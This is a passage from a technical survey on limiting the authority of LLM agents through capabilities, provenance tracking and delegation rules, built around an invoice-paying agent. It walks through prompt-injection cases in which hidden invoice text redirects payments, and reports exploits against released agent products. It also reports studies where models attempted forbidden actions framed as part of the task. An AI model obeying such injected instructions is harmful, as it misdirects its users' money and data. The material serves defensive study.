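| Workflow instructions | Procedure | Extract, save, report |
| Tool description | Available operation and its inputs | The tool for creating an issue |
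| Runtime environment, such as tool results and files | Observed values | The contents of the tables |

A language model proposes the permission, which Zheng and colleagues call a lease. A separate checker, which contains no language model, confirms that each field came from the right source and that the lease doesn't exceed what the user authorized. In the example, the lease covers one issue in one repository and expires after use. If the model fills in the attacker's repository, the checker rejects the lease because nothing in the user's request supports that choice. The lease names the exact destination, so it is closer to an object capability than AgentCap's token is.

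Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, and the checker accepted no unsafe action. It also covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in a separate set. When they treated all four sources as a single trusted source, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 actions it should have refused. It accepted 43% to 50% when they merged only two sources, depending on the pair.

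These results support separating sources, but they come from testing the checker on recorded events, not on a working agent. Zheng and colleagues have not yet measured how often attacks succeed against a complete agent, or how well the system resists attackers who study it.

The clerk asks the invoice agent to "pay today's bills" without giving account numbers, but only the user's request may supply a destination. The clerk would therefore have to authorize a rule for choosing the account, such as "use the account in the ledger".

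Some agents also add tools while they work, such as ones they write themselves. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) keeps the tool menu separate from the agent's capabilities, so a new tool brings no new authority over existing files or services. If the invoice agent wrote a tool for exporting the ledger, the tool would appear on its menu but would fail unless the agent held a capability for the ledger. Zhang's main evaluation recorded no unauthorized effects or wrongful refusals in 119 checks. Zhang also did 42 runs with a real language model but warns that those results apply only to the configuration tested.

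### Deciding what a task needs

All these systems need a policy that defines what a task requires, but a benchmark may not reveal that a policy grants too much authority. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, point out that an attack fails if the model ignores it, even when the defence would have allowed the hostile call. The next attacker can still use the excess authority.

Sharma and colleagues therefore question the defence directly. In one AgentDojo task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a scheduled rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. At each stage of the task, the Ajar software offers the defence calls that the task doesn't need and records which ones it would allow. Each unneeded call *c* has a weight *w*(*c*), from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible payment to someone else. The score is

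leakage = (sum of *w*(*c*) over the unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (sum of *w*(*c*) over all unneeded calls offered).

Suppose Ajar offers four unneeded calls: two reads with a combined weight of 2, a change to the rent payment with a weight of 3, and a payment to a stranger with a weight of 27. A defence that allows only the payment to the stranger has a leakage of 27/32, or 84%. One that blocks only that payment has a leakage of 5/32, or 16%. Ajar also counts how many necessary calls the defence allows, since a defence that refuses everything would have no leakage.

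Sharma and colleagues tested five defences, including Progent and CaMeL. Two differed in leakage by less than 0.009, but the one that leaked less completed 37 percentage points more of the ordinary tasks, so a tight policy doesn't have to be less useful. Leakage also changed with the model that made the decisions and when the researchers repeated the same questions.

#### Policies written by hand

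Experts who know the job can write very effective rules. Shi and colleagues tested this on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks in ten settings, and found that 3.9% of attacks succeeded with model-written rules, compared with 0% with manual ones.

Even careful policy writers make mistakes, and AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy for contradictions before use. In a customer service policy with only eight capabilities, it found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the prerequisite for deletion conflicted with a forbidden combination. The banking policy had a similar fault. Staff would soon notice such errors because they block legitimate work, but they might not notice an unprotected argument until someone exploited it.

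*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes manually written rules as error-prone, even with Progent's tools for checking them. Such rules also take time to write, and a general assistant may receive a request that no rule writer foresaw.

#### Policies written by a model

Progent has a language model write the first policy after reading only the user's request and the list of tools. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this policy alone reduced attack success from 39.9% to 2.5%. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes, and a hostile document can influence them. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, Progent applies the change automatically only when

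*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

Anything else counts as an expansion and needs approval, including a change that removes one permission and adds another. For the invoice agent, restricting payments to one supplier would take effect at once, but adding a new account would need approval. Only 6% of proposed changes in the AgentDojo tests were expansions. The attack success rate fell to 1.0% even when the researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user.

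The solver can show that a new policy allows no more than the old one, but it can't check whether the first policy was right. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that a model working in a single step made errors in 62.5% of policies that were supposed to deny access. The model also left out the ownership condition in 60% of the policies that needed one, so a rule for "the assigned nurse", for example, became a rule for every nurse.

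Models do better when they only have to choose permissions from a list. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), a model's choices for 60 requests matched human labels 97.1% of the time, and 98.8% after people reviewed the disagreements. Most of the remaining errors withheld a permission that the task needed. But a permission from a list is coarser than a rule with conditions, so even a correct choice may give the agent more authority than the task needs.

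A model can also judge each call as it arrives, without a written policy. Anthropic's permission classifier missed 17% of 52 selected overeager actions, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*. In another test, one product's automatic mode approved most out-of-scope actions, according to *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026).

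#### Policies confirmed by users

Adding a human reviewer reduced attack success to 0% in Progent's tests, but Shi and colleagues assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would reject any malicious recipient.

Ordinary users are less careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and 7 went beyond the request, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The first group approved or denied every action. In the second, a model approved the actions it judged safe and referred the rest to the user. The third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

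| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Users set rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excessive actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The model reviewer flagged all seven excessive actions, so every failure in the model-review group occurred because a user approved a flagged action. Users who could set rules mostly postponed the decision, choosing "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive actions. No real money or messages were at risk in the simulation, which may have made people more relaxed. Yan also assigned all later recruits to the rules group, and the difference between the two groups was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

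Frequent prompts make careful review less likely. Users of one coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Parkinson and colleagues, though this doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they stopped reviewing requests because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain anything.

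These findings suggest that systems should ask people rarely, and only about things they can judge. Progent's solver reduces the number of requests by referring only expansions to the user. For the clerk to judge a request, the prompt still has to show the new account number and where it came from, not just the name of a tool.

### A policy for the invoice agent

The invoice job is much the same every day, so the company can have someone write the policy by hand and test it. Under AgentCap, the grants might be:

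| Capability | Prerequisite | Lifetime | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a message in the invoice mailbox | None | 5 minutes | Treat the text as untrusted |
| Look up a supplier in the ledger | Read a message | 5 minutes | Treat the account number as trusted |
| Make a bank transfer | Look up a supplier | 30 seconds | One payment; the account number must have trusted support |
| Read the month's payments | None | 5 minutes | Purpose must be the monthly report |

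The policy does not let the agent send or delete mail, release software or change the ledger. It blocks a hidden instruction to enter a new account number, so the trusted number stays correct. Microsoft's Ring 2 would allow the agent to enter the new number.

The prerequisite for a transfer shows only that the agent has permission to look up suppliers, not that it looked up the supplier on this bill. If the agent handles two bills in one session, it could send the first supplier's money to the second. A separate session for each bill would prevent this.

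The policy author must also decide whether to protect the amount, which comes from the supplier's PDF, in the same way as the account number. If the policy protects it, AgentCap will block payment of any bill whose amount appears only in the PDF. If it doesn't, a supplier can overcharge. The company could record the agreed price in the ledger when it places an order, let the agent pay only that amount, and require the clerk's approval for any bill that differs.

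## How an agent's legitimate authority gets misused

A confused deputy can do serious harm without exceeding its permissions, because it uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. The term comes from an incident around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy calls his account of the incident "nearly true", with some inessential details changed.

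### The compiler and the billing file

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their own programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL.

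1. A customer ran the compiler and gave (SYSX)BILL as the name of the debugging file.
2. The compiler asked the operating system to open the file with that name for writing.
3. The operating system found that the compiler had a home files license and that BILL was in its home directory, so it opened the file.
4. The compiler wrote its debugging output over the billing records.

Every check passed, because the customer was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The customer was not allowed to change BILL, but the system did not check on whose behalf the compiler was acting.

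Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and finds none that works. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse every file in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to files there. It could refuse BILL by name, but then someone would have to update the compiler for each new sensitive file. The code was correct until somebody granted the license.

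A license covering only STAT would have protected the billing records, but the customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and destroyed the statistics. The compiler needs to write to STAT, so its authority to do so is not excessive. Least authority reduces the damage a confused deputy can do, but the deputy can still misuse the authority it needs.

Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority. It was supposed to use its license to write the statistics and the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by choosing one of the two. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority then failed, as it should. But some programs soon needed more than two sources of authority, and some kinds of authority had nothing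 to do with files. The rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen ANDs and ORs.

### The same case with rings

Suppose the compiler runs in ring 2 of a Multics-like system, the customer's program runs in ring 4, and rings 0 to 2 can write to both STAT and BILL. A simple ring comparison uses only the ring of the running program. The compiler is in ring 2, so the system lets it write to BILL, as Tymshare's system did.

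The Multics hardware did better, because it checked an address from a caller against the caller's ring. The result depends on how the customer's choice reaches the compiler:

| What the compiler does | Ring used in the check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Writes to STAT through its own pointer | 2 | Allowed, correctly |
| Writes to the customer's file through the customer's pointer | 4 | Allowed, correctly |
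| Writes to BILL through the customer's pointer | 4 | Refused, correctly |
| Opens BILL from a name the customer typed, then writes to it | 2 | Allowed, wrongly |
| Adds a charge to BILL, using a false figure from the customer | 2 | Allowed, wrongly |

Tymshare's accident matches the fourth row. A ring number stays with an address but not with a file name, which is only a string of characters. When the compiler opens a file by name through the supervisor, it gets a new pointer that is valid for ring 2. The compiler's programmer could prevent the accident by raising the ring number in that pointer to 4, since Schroeder and Saltzer's design lets a procedure take on the lesser rights of a higher-numbered ring for a single reference. This amounts to switching between two authorities, and it works only if the programmer remembers to do it.

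In the last row, the compiler writes to the right file for the right reason, and the only error is a false figure. The hardware can't detect this error because it checks which memory a program may read and write, not whether a number is true.

### Passing a file instead of a name

With capabilities, the compiler opens files using the capabilities it has been given instead of file names. It uses its own capability for STAT to write statistics, and one that the customer supplies with the request to write debugging output. Customers can pass on only the capabilities they hold, and no ordinary customer holds one for BILL or STAT. The attack fails because the customer can't refer to the billing file.

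At Tymshare the customer supplied the name and the license supplied the permission, whereas a capability combines the two.

The capability systems of Hardy's group were usually smaller than comparable access-list systems, although he had feared that capabilities would fill most of a system's storage. They were smaller because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms. But he warned that adding capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes gave a system the disadvantages of both. Companies that deploy agents face this risk, because they usually add capability tokens to services that still accept ordinary passwords and keys. For example, if the invoice agent can find the bank password, it can make payments without a payment capability.

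### A changed payee on an invoice

The invoice agent's payment tool takes an account number as text, just as the compiler took a file name. Suppose supplier A sends a bill for €1,200 with a hidden line that gives a stranger's account number and tells the agent to pay there, and the agent follows the instruction. Whether the money leaves the company depends on how the company controls the agent's payments. It might use a tier check, a tool menu that includes the payment tool, a general payment capability that covers any transfer from the company's account, or a payee capability that covers only payments to supplier A at the account in the ledger.

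The table shows what each control does with four requests from an agent in Microsoft's Ring 1, the tier that payments require:

| Request | Tier check | Tool menu | Payment capability | Payee capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €1,200 to supplier A | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Pay €1,200 to the stranger | Allows | Allows | Allows | Blocks |
| Pay €12,000 to supplier A | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows, unless it has a limit |
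| Release software | Allows | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

Only the payee capability prevents payment to a changed payee. The general payment capability is unforgeable, and a gateway may check its signature and expiry date on every call, but the capability still lets the agent choose the account. A capability protects against confused-deputy attacks only if it identifies the specific thing an attacker would want to change.

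The payee capability still depends on a ledger that the agent can't edit. The agent must also get the capability for the right supplier. If it requests one using a supplier name from the PDF, whoever wrote the PDF can influence which supplier the company pays.

### What agent frameworks check by default

Developers often build agents with a framework, which is ready-made code that passes the model's requests to tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined three frameworks in June: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Agent Toolkit from the payment company Stripe. The "capability gates" in the title are tool menus.

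Mellafe Zuvic audited specific public versions of the source code to see what happens between a model's request and the tool's execution, looking for a check that uses fixed rules, examines the actual argument values, and refuses the call if anything goes wrong. None of the three had one by default.

LangChain looks up the requested tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs the tool. Developers who want a human approval step have to add it themselves. LlamaIndex works similarly. If the model requests a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model but does not treat the request as a security event. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the list of actions and the scope of the access key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

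Checking an argument's format doesn't catch a changed payee, because an attacker's account number is as well formed as the supplier's. To demonstrate this, Mellafe Zuvic connected LangChain to a simulated shop and submitted a fixed request to redirect the shop's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain carried out the request, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result.

The audit covers only defaults, so an application that adds its own checks may be safe. Mellafe Zuvic attacked no live service, did not examine the software on Stripe's own servers, and did not report the findings as vulnerabilities in the frameworks. The documentation leaves authorization to the developer, but a developer who assumes that a tool menu handles it will build a confused deputy.

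#### How often models make the request

A missing check matters only if models make unauthorized requests. Mellafe Zuvic reports results from a companion test of 27 models, in which each attack presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. On average, the 12 cheaper models attempted the action in 60.3% of trials and the 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

These figures count attempted actions. The test environment prevented the actions from having any real effect, so a model's request for a forbidden payment counted as a successful attack even though no money moved.

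The averages also combine very different rates. GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the request every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never did. Some flagship models had high rates too, and Mellafe Zuvic gives no confidence interval for the gap between the two groups. Companies may prefer cheap models for routine work such as invoices, but the study didn't measure which models they use.

The wording of the attack had a large effect on some models. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28.3% of trials when the attack was a plain demand, and in 100% when the action was presented as part of the task. With the same change, Mistral Large's rate rose from 2.7% to 45.9%, but the rate for Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, fell from 24% to 4% in Spanish. All the attacks came from one author, used a single route into the agent and lasted a single turn, so rates in ordinary use could be quite different.

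#### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a program that checks each request before the tool runs. It allows a request only if it meets four conditions:

1. The policy lists the tool.
2. Every restricted argument, such as the account, has an approved value.
3. The amount is an ordinary number between zero and the policy's limit.
4. If the policy requires it, the request comes with a trusted idempotency key, a code that prevents a repeated request from taking effect twice.

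If the check causes an error, ScopeGate refuses the request. The list of approved accounts must come from the company's records. No model may write or extend it, even indirectly, because the text that corrupts the request could then also corrupt the list.

ScopeGate refused the payout request that LangChain had carried out. It also refused all 48 hand-written attempts to get around it with tricks such as altered spellings and strange number formats. Mellafe Zuvic then had another model attack it over 40 rounds, telling the model why ScopeGate refused each request. The attacker made 29 valid but unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. It allowed all ten legitimate requests in a separate test.

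One of the hand-written attacks had exposed a bug in an early version of ScopeGate. That version refused amounts above the limit, but it let through NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers never treat as greater than any number. The current version accepts an amount only if it can confirm that the amount is in range.

Since ScopeGate follows fixed rules, the zeros show that it handles these particular inputs correctly, but they don't give the probability that the next attack will fail. If the ledger contains 200 approved suppliers, ScopeGate's list of accounts also lets the agent pay any bill to any of them, which the payee capability doesn't.

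### Confused deputies in released products

In 2026, security researchers demonstrated misuse of legitimate authority in products from Anthropic and Amazon. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that the firm Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, a browser extension that lets Claude act on web pages. The extension had nine built-in tasks that started when the user clicked, but it didn't verify that the click came from a person. Another extension in the same browser could imitate a click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

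In this case, Claude had permission to read the mail and was supposed to perform the task, so nobody had to deceive it with hidden text. A tier check or a capability for the mailbox would have allowed the request, but nothing checked who had made it.

The Amazon case is closer to Hardy's. Smith (2026) reports in *A Package Name Was All It Took* that Sergio Garcia, a researcher at BeyondTrust, found flaws in a function that lets agents install additional software in an isolated environment. The function put the requested package's name into a command, so a specially written name could make the environment also run other commands. If the customer had given the environment access to an Amazon cloud account, those commands could obtain temporary credentials for the account and do anything the credentials permitted.

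Amazon's first fix checked names more strictly, but Garcia found a way around it. The later fix marks each name as text, so the program that runs commands no longer interprets any part of it as an instruction. The isolation held throughout, so the damage an attacker could do depended on the permissions the customer had attached.

That repair was possible because a command interpreter can separate text from instructions. Language models have no such separation, which is why David C calls them "inherently confusable" deputies.

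### When one model holds both permissions

In Hardy's capability solution, the compiler still holds two permissions, one for the statistics file and one for the customer's file. It doesn't mix them up because a programmer decided in advance which permission each line of code would use, and nothing the customer types can change that. An agent decides which permission to use while it works, and the text it has read affects the decision.

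Suppose the invoice agent handles bills from suppliers A and B and holds a payee capability for each. A hidden line in A's PDF causes the agent to treat €9,000 owed to B as owed to A, so it uses its capability for A to pay A the €9,000. The capability is genuine and the account number is correct for A, but the agent should have used its capability for B to pay that debt.

*Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) describes this problem in general terms. Capabilities deal with the classic confused deputy, in which a program handles one request. In longer work, a program may hold permissions from several unrelated sources at once. Let *C*₀ be the set of permissions that belongs to the original request, with each permission written as a pair (*o*, *r*) of an object and a right. The program has mixed up its authority if it serves that request with a permission

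(*o*, *r*) ∉ *C*₀

that it happens to hold for some other reason. To prevent this, the permissions available at every later step must be a subset of *C*₀.

For A's bill, *C*₀ might contain the rights to read the bill, read A's ledger record, and pay A up to €1,200. A separate session for each bill keeps the agent within this set. This protection comes from how the company divides the work, and the capabilities enforce that division.

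Even a perfect division of permissions leaves some attacks possible. Suppose the company also lets the agent e-mail supplier A with questions about a bill, and one session needs both that permission and access to the company's confidential price list. A hidden instruction could make the agent send A the prices that A's competitors charge. The agent would stay within the permissions the task requires, and only the content of the e-mail would be wrong.

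#### What capabilities provably prevent

Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved in 2016 that capabilities alone can't prevent every attack of this kind. They began with an exact definition. A program is free of confused deputy attacks if at least one of these conditions holds for each resource that an attacker wants to change:

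- Nothing the attacker does affects the final content of the resource.
- The attacker could have written that content directly, without the program's help.

One study used a small model language in which some code belongs to the attacker and some to a more privileged deputy. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker tells the deputy which resource to change, as Tymshare's customer did, but not attacks in which the deputy already holds the right capability and the attacker influences what it writes.

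Rajani and colleagues compared capabilities with provenance tracking, which labels each value with the sources that have influenced it. A simple version tracks values that a program copies. A full version also tracks influence through choices, such as when a setting the attacker controls determines whether a program writes 41 or 42.

| Attacker's influence | Capabilities | Tracking copied values | Tracking choices as well |
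|---|---|---|---|
| Names the protected resource | Prevent the attack | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Supplies a value that the deputy copies into it | Don't prevent it | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Affects which value the deputy writes | Don't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Prevents it |

Capabilities would prevent all these attacks if the deputy held no capability for anything the attacker wanted to change. An invoice agent that met this condition could not pay anyone, and Rajani and colleagues point out that the condition makes the language useless for almost any practical purpose.

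When the payment tool accepts an account number as text, the deputy can copy the supplier's false number into the payment. The payee capability prevents this because the deputy must identify the payee with a capability, and the stranger has none to offer. The amount is still an ordinary value, so the supplier can still inflate it.

Full tracking prevents every attack in the table but also stops some harmless programs. It would be especially restrictive for an agent because a PDF may influence everything the model does after opening it. A strict version of the Multics check would be restrictive for the same reason.

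David C recommends a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If that person isn't allowed to make a payment, another program or model would have to make it, using only a few extracted values, much as CaMeL separates planning from reading.

Some influence is legitimate. Tymshare's customers affected their own bills by choosing what to compile, and a supplier has to be able to tell the company how much it is owed. Rajani and colleagues let programmers "endorse" a section of code, which exempts it from the definition. For the invoice agent, the company might endorse a small program that accepts an amount from a PDF only if it matches the order. The guarantee no longer covers the endorsed code, so that code has to be correct.

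### Checking where an argument came from

AgentCap, by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, tracks the provenance of protected arguments, such as the recipient of a payment. The policy author labels the user's request and certain fields that the company controls as trusted, and free text from documents and tools as untrusted. As the agent works, AgentCap records which values each source has supplied. It refuses a protected argument if the value appeared only in untrusted sources.

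The check doesn't try to work out what the model was thinking, and it doesn't ban a value for appearing in a PDF. Most bills contain the supplier's real account number, and AgentCap accepts that number if the ledger contains it too. Suppose the agent has looked up suppliers A and B and is about to pay A's bill:

| Account the agent proposes | Where the number appeared | AgentCap's decision |
|---|---|---|
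| Supplier A's | Ledger and PDF | Allows |
| Stranger's | PDF only | Refuses |
| Supplier B's | Ledger | Allows |

AgentCap thus blocks the changed payee even though its payment token doesn't name a payee. Expiry dates and call limits can't replace this check. In one of Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's controlled scenarios, AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work, while a system that limited only the lifetime and number of calls allowed eight calls before its budget ran out.

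The gaps that let some attacks through in AgentCap's benchmark tests could also appear in the invoice job. The policy author might leave the amount unprotected, or overlook a notes field in the ledger that suppliers can fill in, so that an account number in the notes could count as trusted. The agent can also tell the clerk that supplier A has changed banks. AgentCap doesn't check that message because it involves no tool call, but the clerk may believe it and has the authority to update the ledger.

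*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) makes a similar case for checking a call's arguments individually. A system that judges the whole call at once must either allow calls that outside text has influenced, which lets attackers redirect payments, or block them all, which stops the agent from acting on anything it reads. The paper's system, PACT, assigns each argument a role and applies a stricter rule to arguments that direct authority, such as a destination, than to those that carry content.

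In diagnostic tests, PACT blocked every attack and allowed all the legitimate work, but the tests supplied the true source of every value. A deployed system has to infer the sources itself, which is easy when a model copies an account number exactly and harder when it summarizes or combines documents.

### Checking what the user wanted

The last row of the AgentCap table shows a different kind of error. Supplier B's account number comes from the ledger, a trusted source, but it is the wrong number for A's bill. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) calls such a value "trusted-but-unauthorized". In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager", and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. This can happen without an attacker, for instance when a directory is out of date.

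IntentFlow checks the source of each argument that directs authority and compares the argument with a record of what the user asked for. The researchers tested it on 50 attacks that used wrong values from trusted sources and on 50 legitimate tasks. For comparison, they also wrote simplified versions of CaMeL's and Progent's checks. The attack figures count corrupted calls that ran.

| Check | Attacks that ran, of 50 | Legitimate tasks that ran, of 50 |
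|---|---|---|
| Source only | 50 | 50 |
| Simplified Progent | 39 | 46 |
| Simplified CaMeL | 0 | 34 |
| IntentFlow | 0 | 50 |

The simplified CaMeL check accepted a value only if it appeared word for word in the user's request, so it rejected tasks in which the user wrote "my manager" instead of an address. IntentFlow looks up such phrases in a directory that people maintain by hand.

In a larger test with 200 attacks, 50.5% succeeded when only the source was checked, and 12% succeeded against IntentFlow. The 24 attacks that succeeded against IntentFlow all changed the content of a message, event or file, but none changed a recipient, file location or other argument that directs authority. Ameur and colleagues had excluded such content changes from their security goal, so a phishing message to the correct recipient could still get through.

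These results depend on information that a real system would have to infer. The researchers supplied the correct record of each user's intent, marked which documents contained attacks, and declared which arguments directed authority. When IntentFlow inferred the roles of arguments in six outside products, it missed 25.9% of those that directed authority, and a missed argument does not get the strict check.

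Being strict also meant blocking legitimate requests that were hard to interpret. In a separate test of requests to network addresses, IntentFlow blocked all 30 attacks but allowed only 14 of 30 legitimate requests. Asking the user about unclear cases raised that number to 28, assuming the user always answered correctly.

The clerk's request to "pay today's bills" gives such a system little to compare each payment with. The company could fill this gap by having a program match each bill to an open purchase order and issue a capability to pay that order's supplier once, up to the agreed price. A hidden line could then make the agent pay a genuine order too early or not at all, but it could not choose the payee or make the agent pay more than the agreed price.

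## Passing authority from one agent to another

When the invoice agent asks the formatting agent for the monthly report, it hands over some of its authority along with the data. The formatter only needs to read the month's payments and save one report. Some text in the payment list, such as a supplier's description of its goods, comes from strangers and may contain a hidden instruction. A supplier might therefore be able to influence how the formatter uses any authority it receives.

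With both tiers and capabilities, an agent can't pass on more authority than it has. The two differ in how precisely the agent can limit the authority it passes on.

### A ceiling on the child's ring

In Microsoft's toolkit, an agent that delegates work is the parent and the agent that receives it is the child. Under Microsoft's draft ring specification, the child may not be more privileged than the parent. Since lower numbers mean more privilege,

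child's ring number ≥ parent's effective ring number.

This limits how much privilege an agent can pass on but doesn't require it to pass on less than it has. If the invoice agent is in Ring 1 so that it can pay bills, it may register the formatter in Ring 1 too, and the ring check would then let the formatter pay a stranger.

The word "effective" means that temporary elevation counts. An agent that normally works in Ring 2 could register a Ring 1 child during a five-minute elevation. The parent returns to Ring 2 when the time runs out, but the specification doesn't require the child to move down with it.

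A careful company would run the formatter in the least privileged ring in which it can work. Reading the payments requires only Ring 3, but saving a report is a reversible change, which requires Ring 2. Ring 2 also lets the formatter change account numbers in the ledger, start other programs and contact approved network destinations.

A new formatter may not qualify for Ring 2. Child agents don't inherit their parent's trust score, according to Microsoft's tutorial *Multi-Agent Delegation Chains*. Like any new agent, the formatter would therefore start below the score required for Ring 2, even with a verified sponsor. A company that creates a new formatter every month would face this problem each time.

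### Narrowing each part of a grant

The toolkit has a separate rule for permissions. In Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026), also a draft specification, each agent has a list of text labels such as `read:data`, and a child agent's list must be a subset of its parent's. The parent signs each step, and a chain has at most five steps by default. A company could use these lists to deny the formatter access to the ledger even in Ring 2.

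The draft has two weak points. A credential that doesn't list any resources works for all of them, so `read:data` alone may allow the formatter to read everything. And if the software checking a chain doesn't know a parent's identity, it doesn't verify that parent's signature, so an attacker could invent a parent and pass the check. Microsoft also describes a stricter check that requires every parent to be in a registry.

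AgentCap, the token system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, compares the child's token with the parent's field by field. Let *a* be the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls allowed, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. The child's values, marked with a prime, must satisfy

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e*, *d′* < *d*.

Because *d* falls at every step, every delegation chain must end. The policy must also contain a rule that lets the parent's type of agent delegate to the child's type. Each delegating agent signs the token it passes on, and the gateway checks every signature from the last token back to the one the policy engine issued.

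A token's action and resource stay fixed, so an agent with a token for all payment records can't narrow it to November's records. Whoever writes the policy has to define "this month's payments" as a separate resource.

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, let agents narrow these parts as well. A grant in their system names its holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the holder may move, the permitted operations, the permitted destinations (called sinks) and the remaining depth of delegation. Labels identify the kinds of data, and the program that fetches the data attaches them. An agent with grant *G* can create a child grant *G′* only if

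- purpose(*G′*) ⪯ purpose(*G*)
- labels(*G′*) ⊆ labels(*G*)
- operations(*G′*) ⊆ operations(*G*)
- sinks(*G′*) ⊆ sinks(*G*)
- depth(*G′*) < depth(*G*).

The symbol ⪯ means "the same purpose or part of it". The software compares the names, so `contract.summarize/format` counts as part of `contract.summarize`. In the paper's example, an agent that summarizes a confidential contract may read, transform, transmit and delegate, and it may send results to the user or to internal systems. It gives its formatter only the rights to transform and transmit, and only to the user. If the agent tries to add an outside web address as a destination, the monitor rejects the grant before the formatter starts work.

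With AgentCap, the invoice company's formatter might hold two tokens, one for reading the month's payments and one for saving the report. With DelegateGuard, it might hold one grant covering payment data, the operations needed for the report, and the reports folder. Its remaining depth is zero in both cases.

| What the formatter tries | Ring 2 | AgentCap | DelegateGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the month's payments | Allows | Allows | Allows |
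| Save the report | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Change an account number in the ledger | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Delegate its authority to a helper | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Pay a bill | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |

Under all these rules, a parent must hold all the authority its children need. The invoice agent never saves reports itself, but it needs a token for saving them so that it can pass one on. An agent that coordinates ten specialists must hold at least the combined authority of all ten, so an attacker gains the most by compromising it. The company can avoid this by having the policy engine issue the formatter's token directly, rather than through the invoice agent.

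The requirement that a child agent can't exceed its parent's permissions is easy to overlook. *Governance at the Speed of Agents*, a Microsoft blog post (Siddique, 2026), explains the requirement, but in its sample code the parent plans to read a balance and transfer funds, while the child plans to send a notification. A strict subset rule would reject that child because the parent's plan doesn't include sending a notification.

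### Narrowing a token without asking its issuer

DelegateGuard keeps all grants in one table, so an agent must contact the monitor each time it delegates. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token whose permissions the holder can narrow without contacting a monitor.

Macaroons rely on HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a message into a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the key. Each code in a macaroon serves as the key for the next one.

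Suppose the company's accounting service has a secret key *K*, and the invoice agent wants to give the formatter read-only access to November's payments.

1. The service chooses a random identifier *N* and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, *N*). It gives *N* and *s*₀ to the invoice agent as a token for all payment records.
2. The invoice agent adds a restriction by computing *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "month = November").
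3. It adds another by computing *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "operation = read").
4. It gives the formatter *N*, the text of both restrictions and *s*₂. It keeps *s*₀ and *s*₁.
5. The formatter sends all of this to the service with its request. The service starts from *K*, recomputes the chain and compares the result with *s*₂. It then checks that the request meets both restrictions.

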